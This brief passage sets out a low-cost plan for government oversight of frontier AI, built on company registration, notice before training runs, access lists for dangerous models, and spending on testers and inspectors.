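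A government with a small budget could start by registering companies and requiring a brief notice before each frontier training run. It could then add lists of who can use the models it considers especially dangerous, and spend most of the money on testers and inspectors. It would have less detail about ordinary models, but officials would know which models to test before release.
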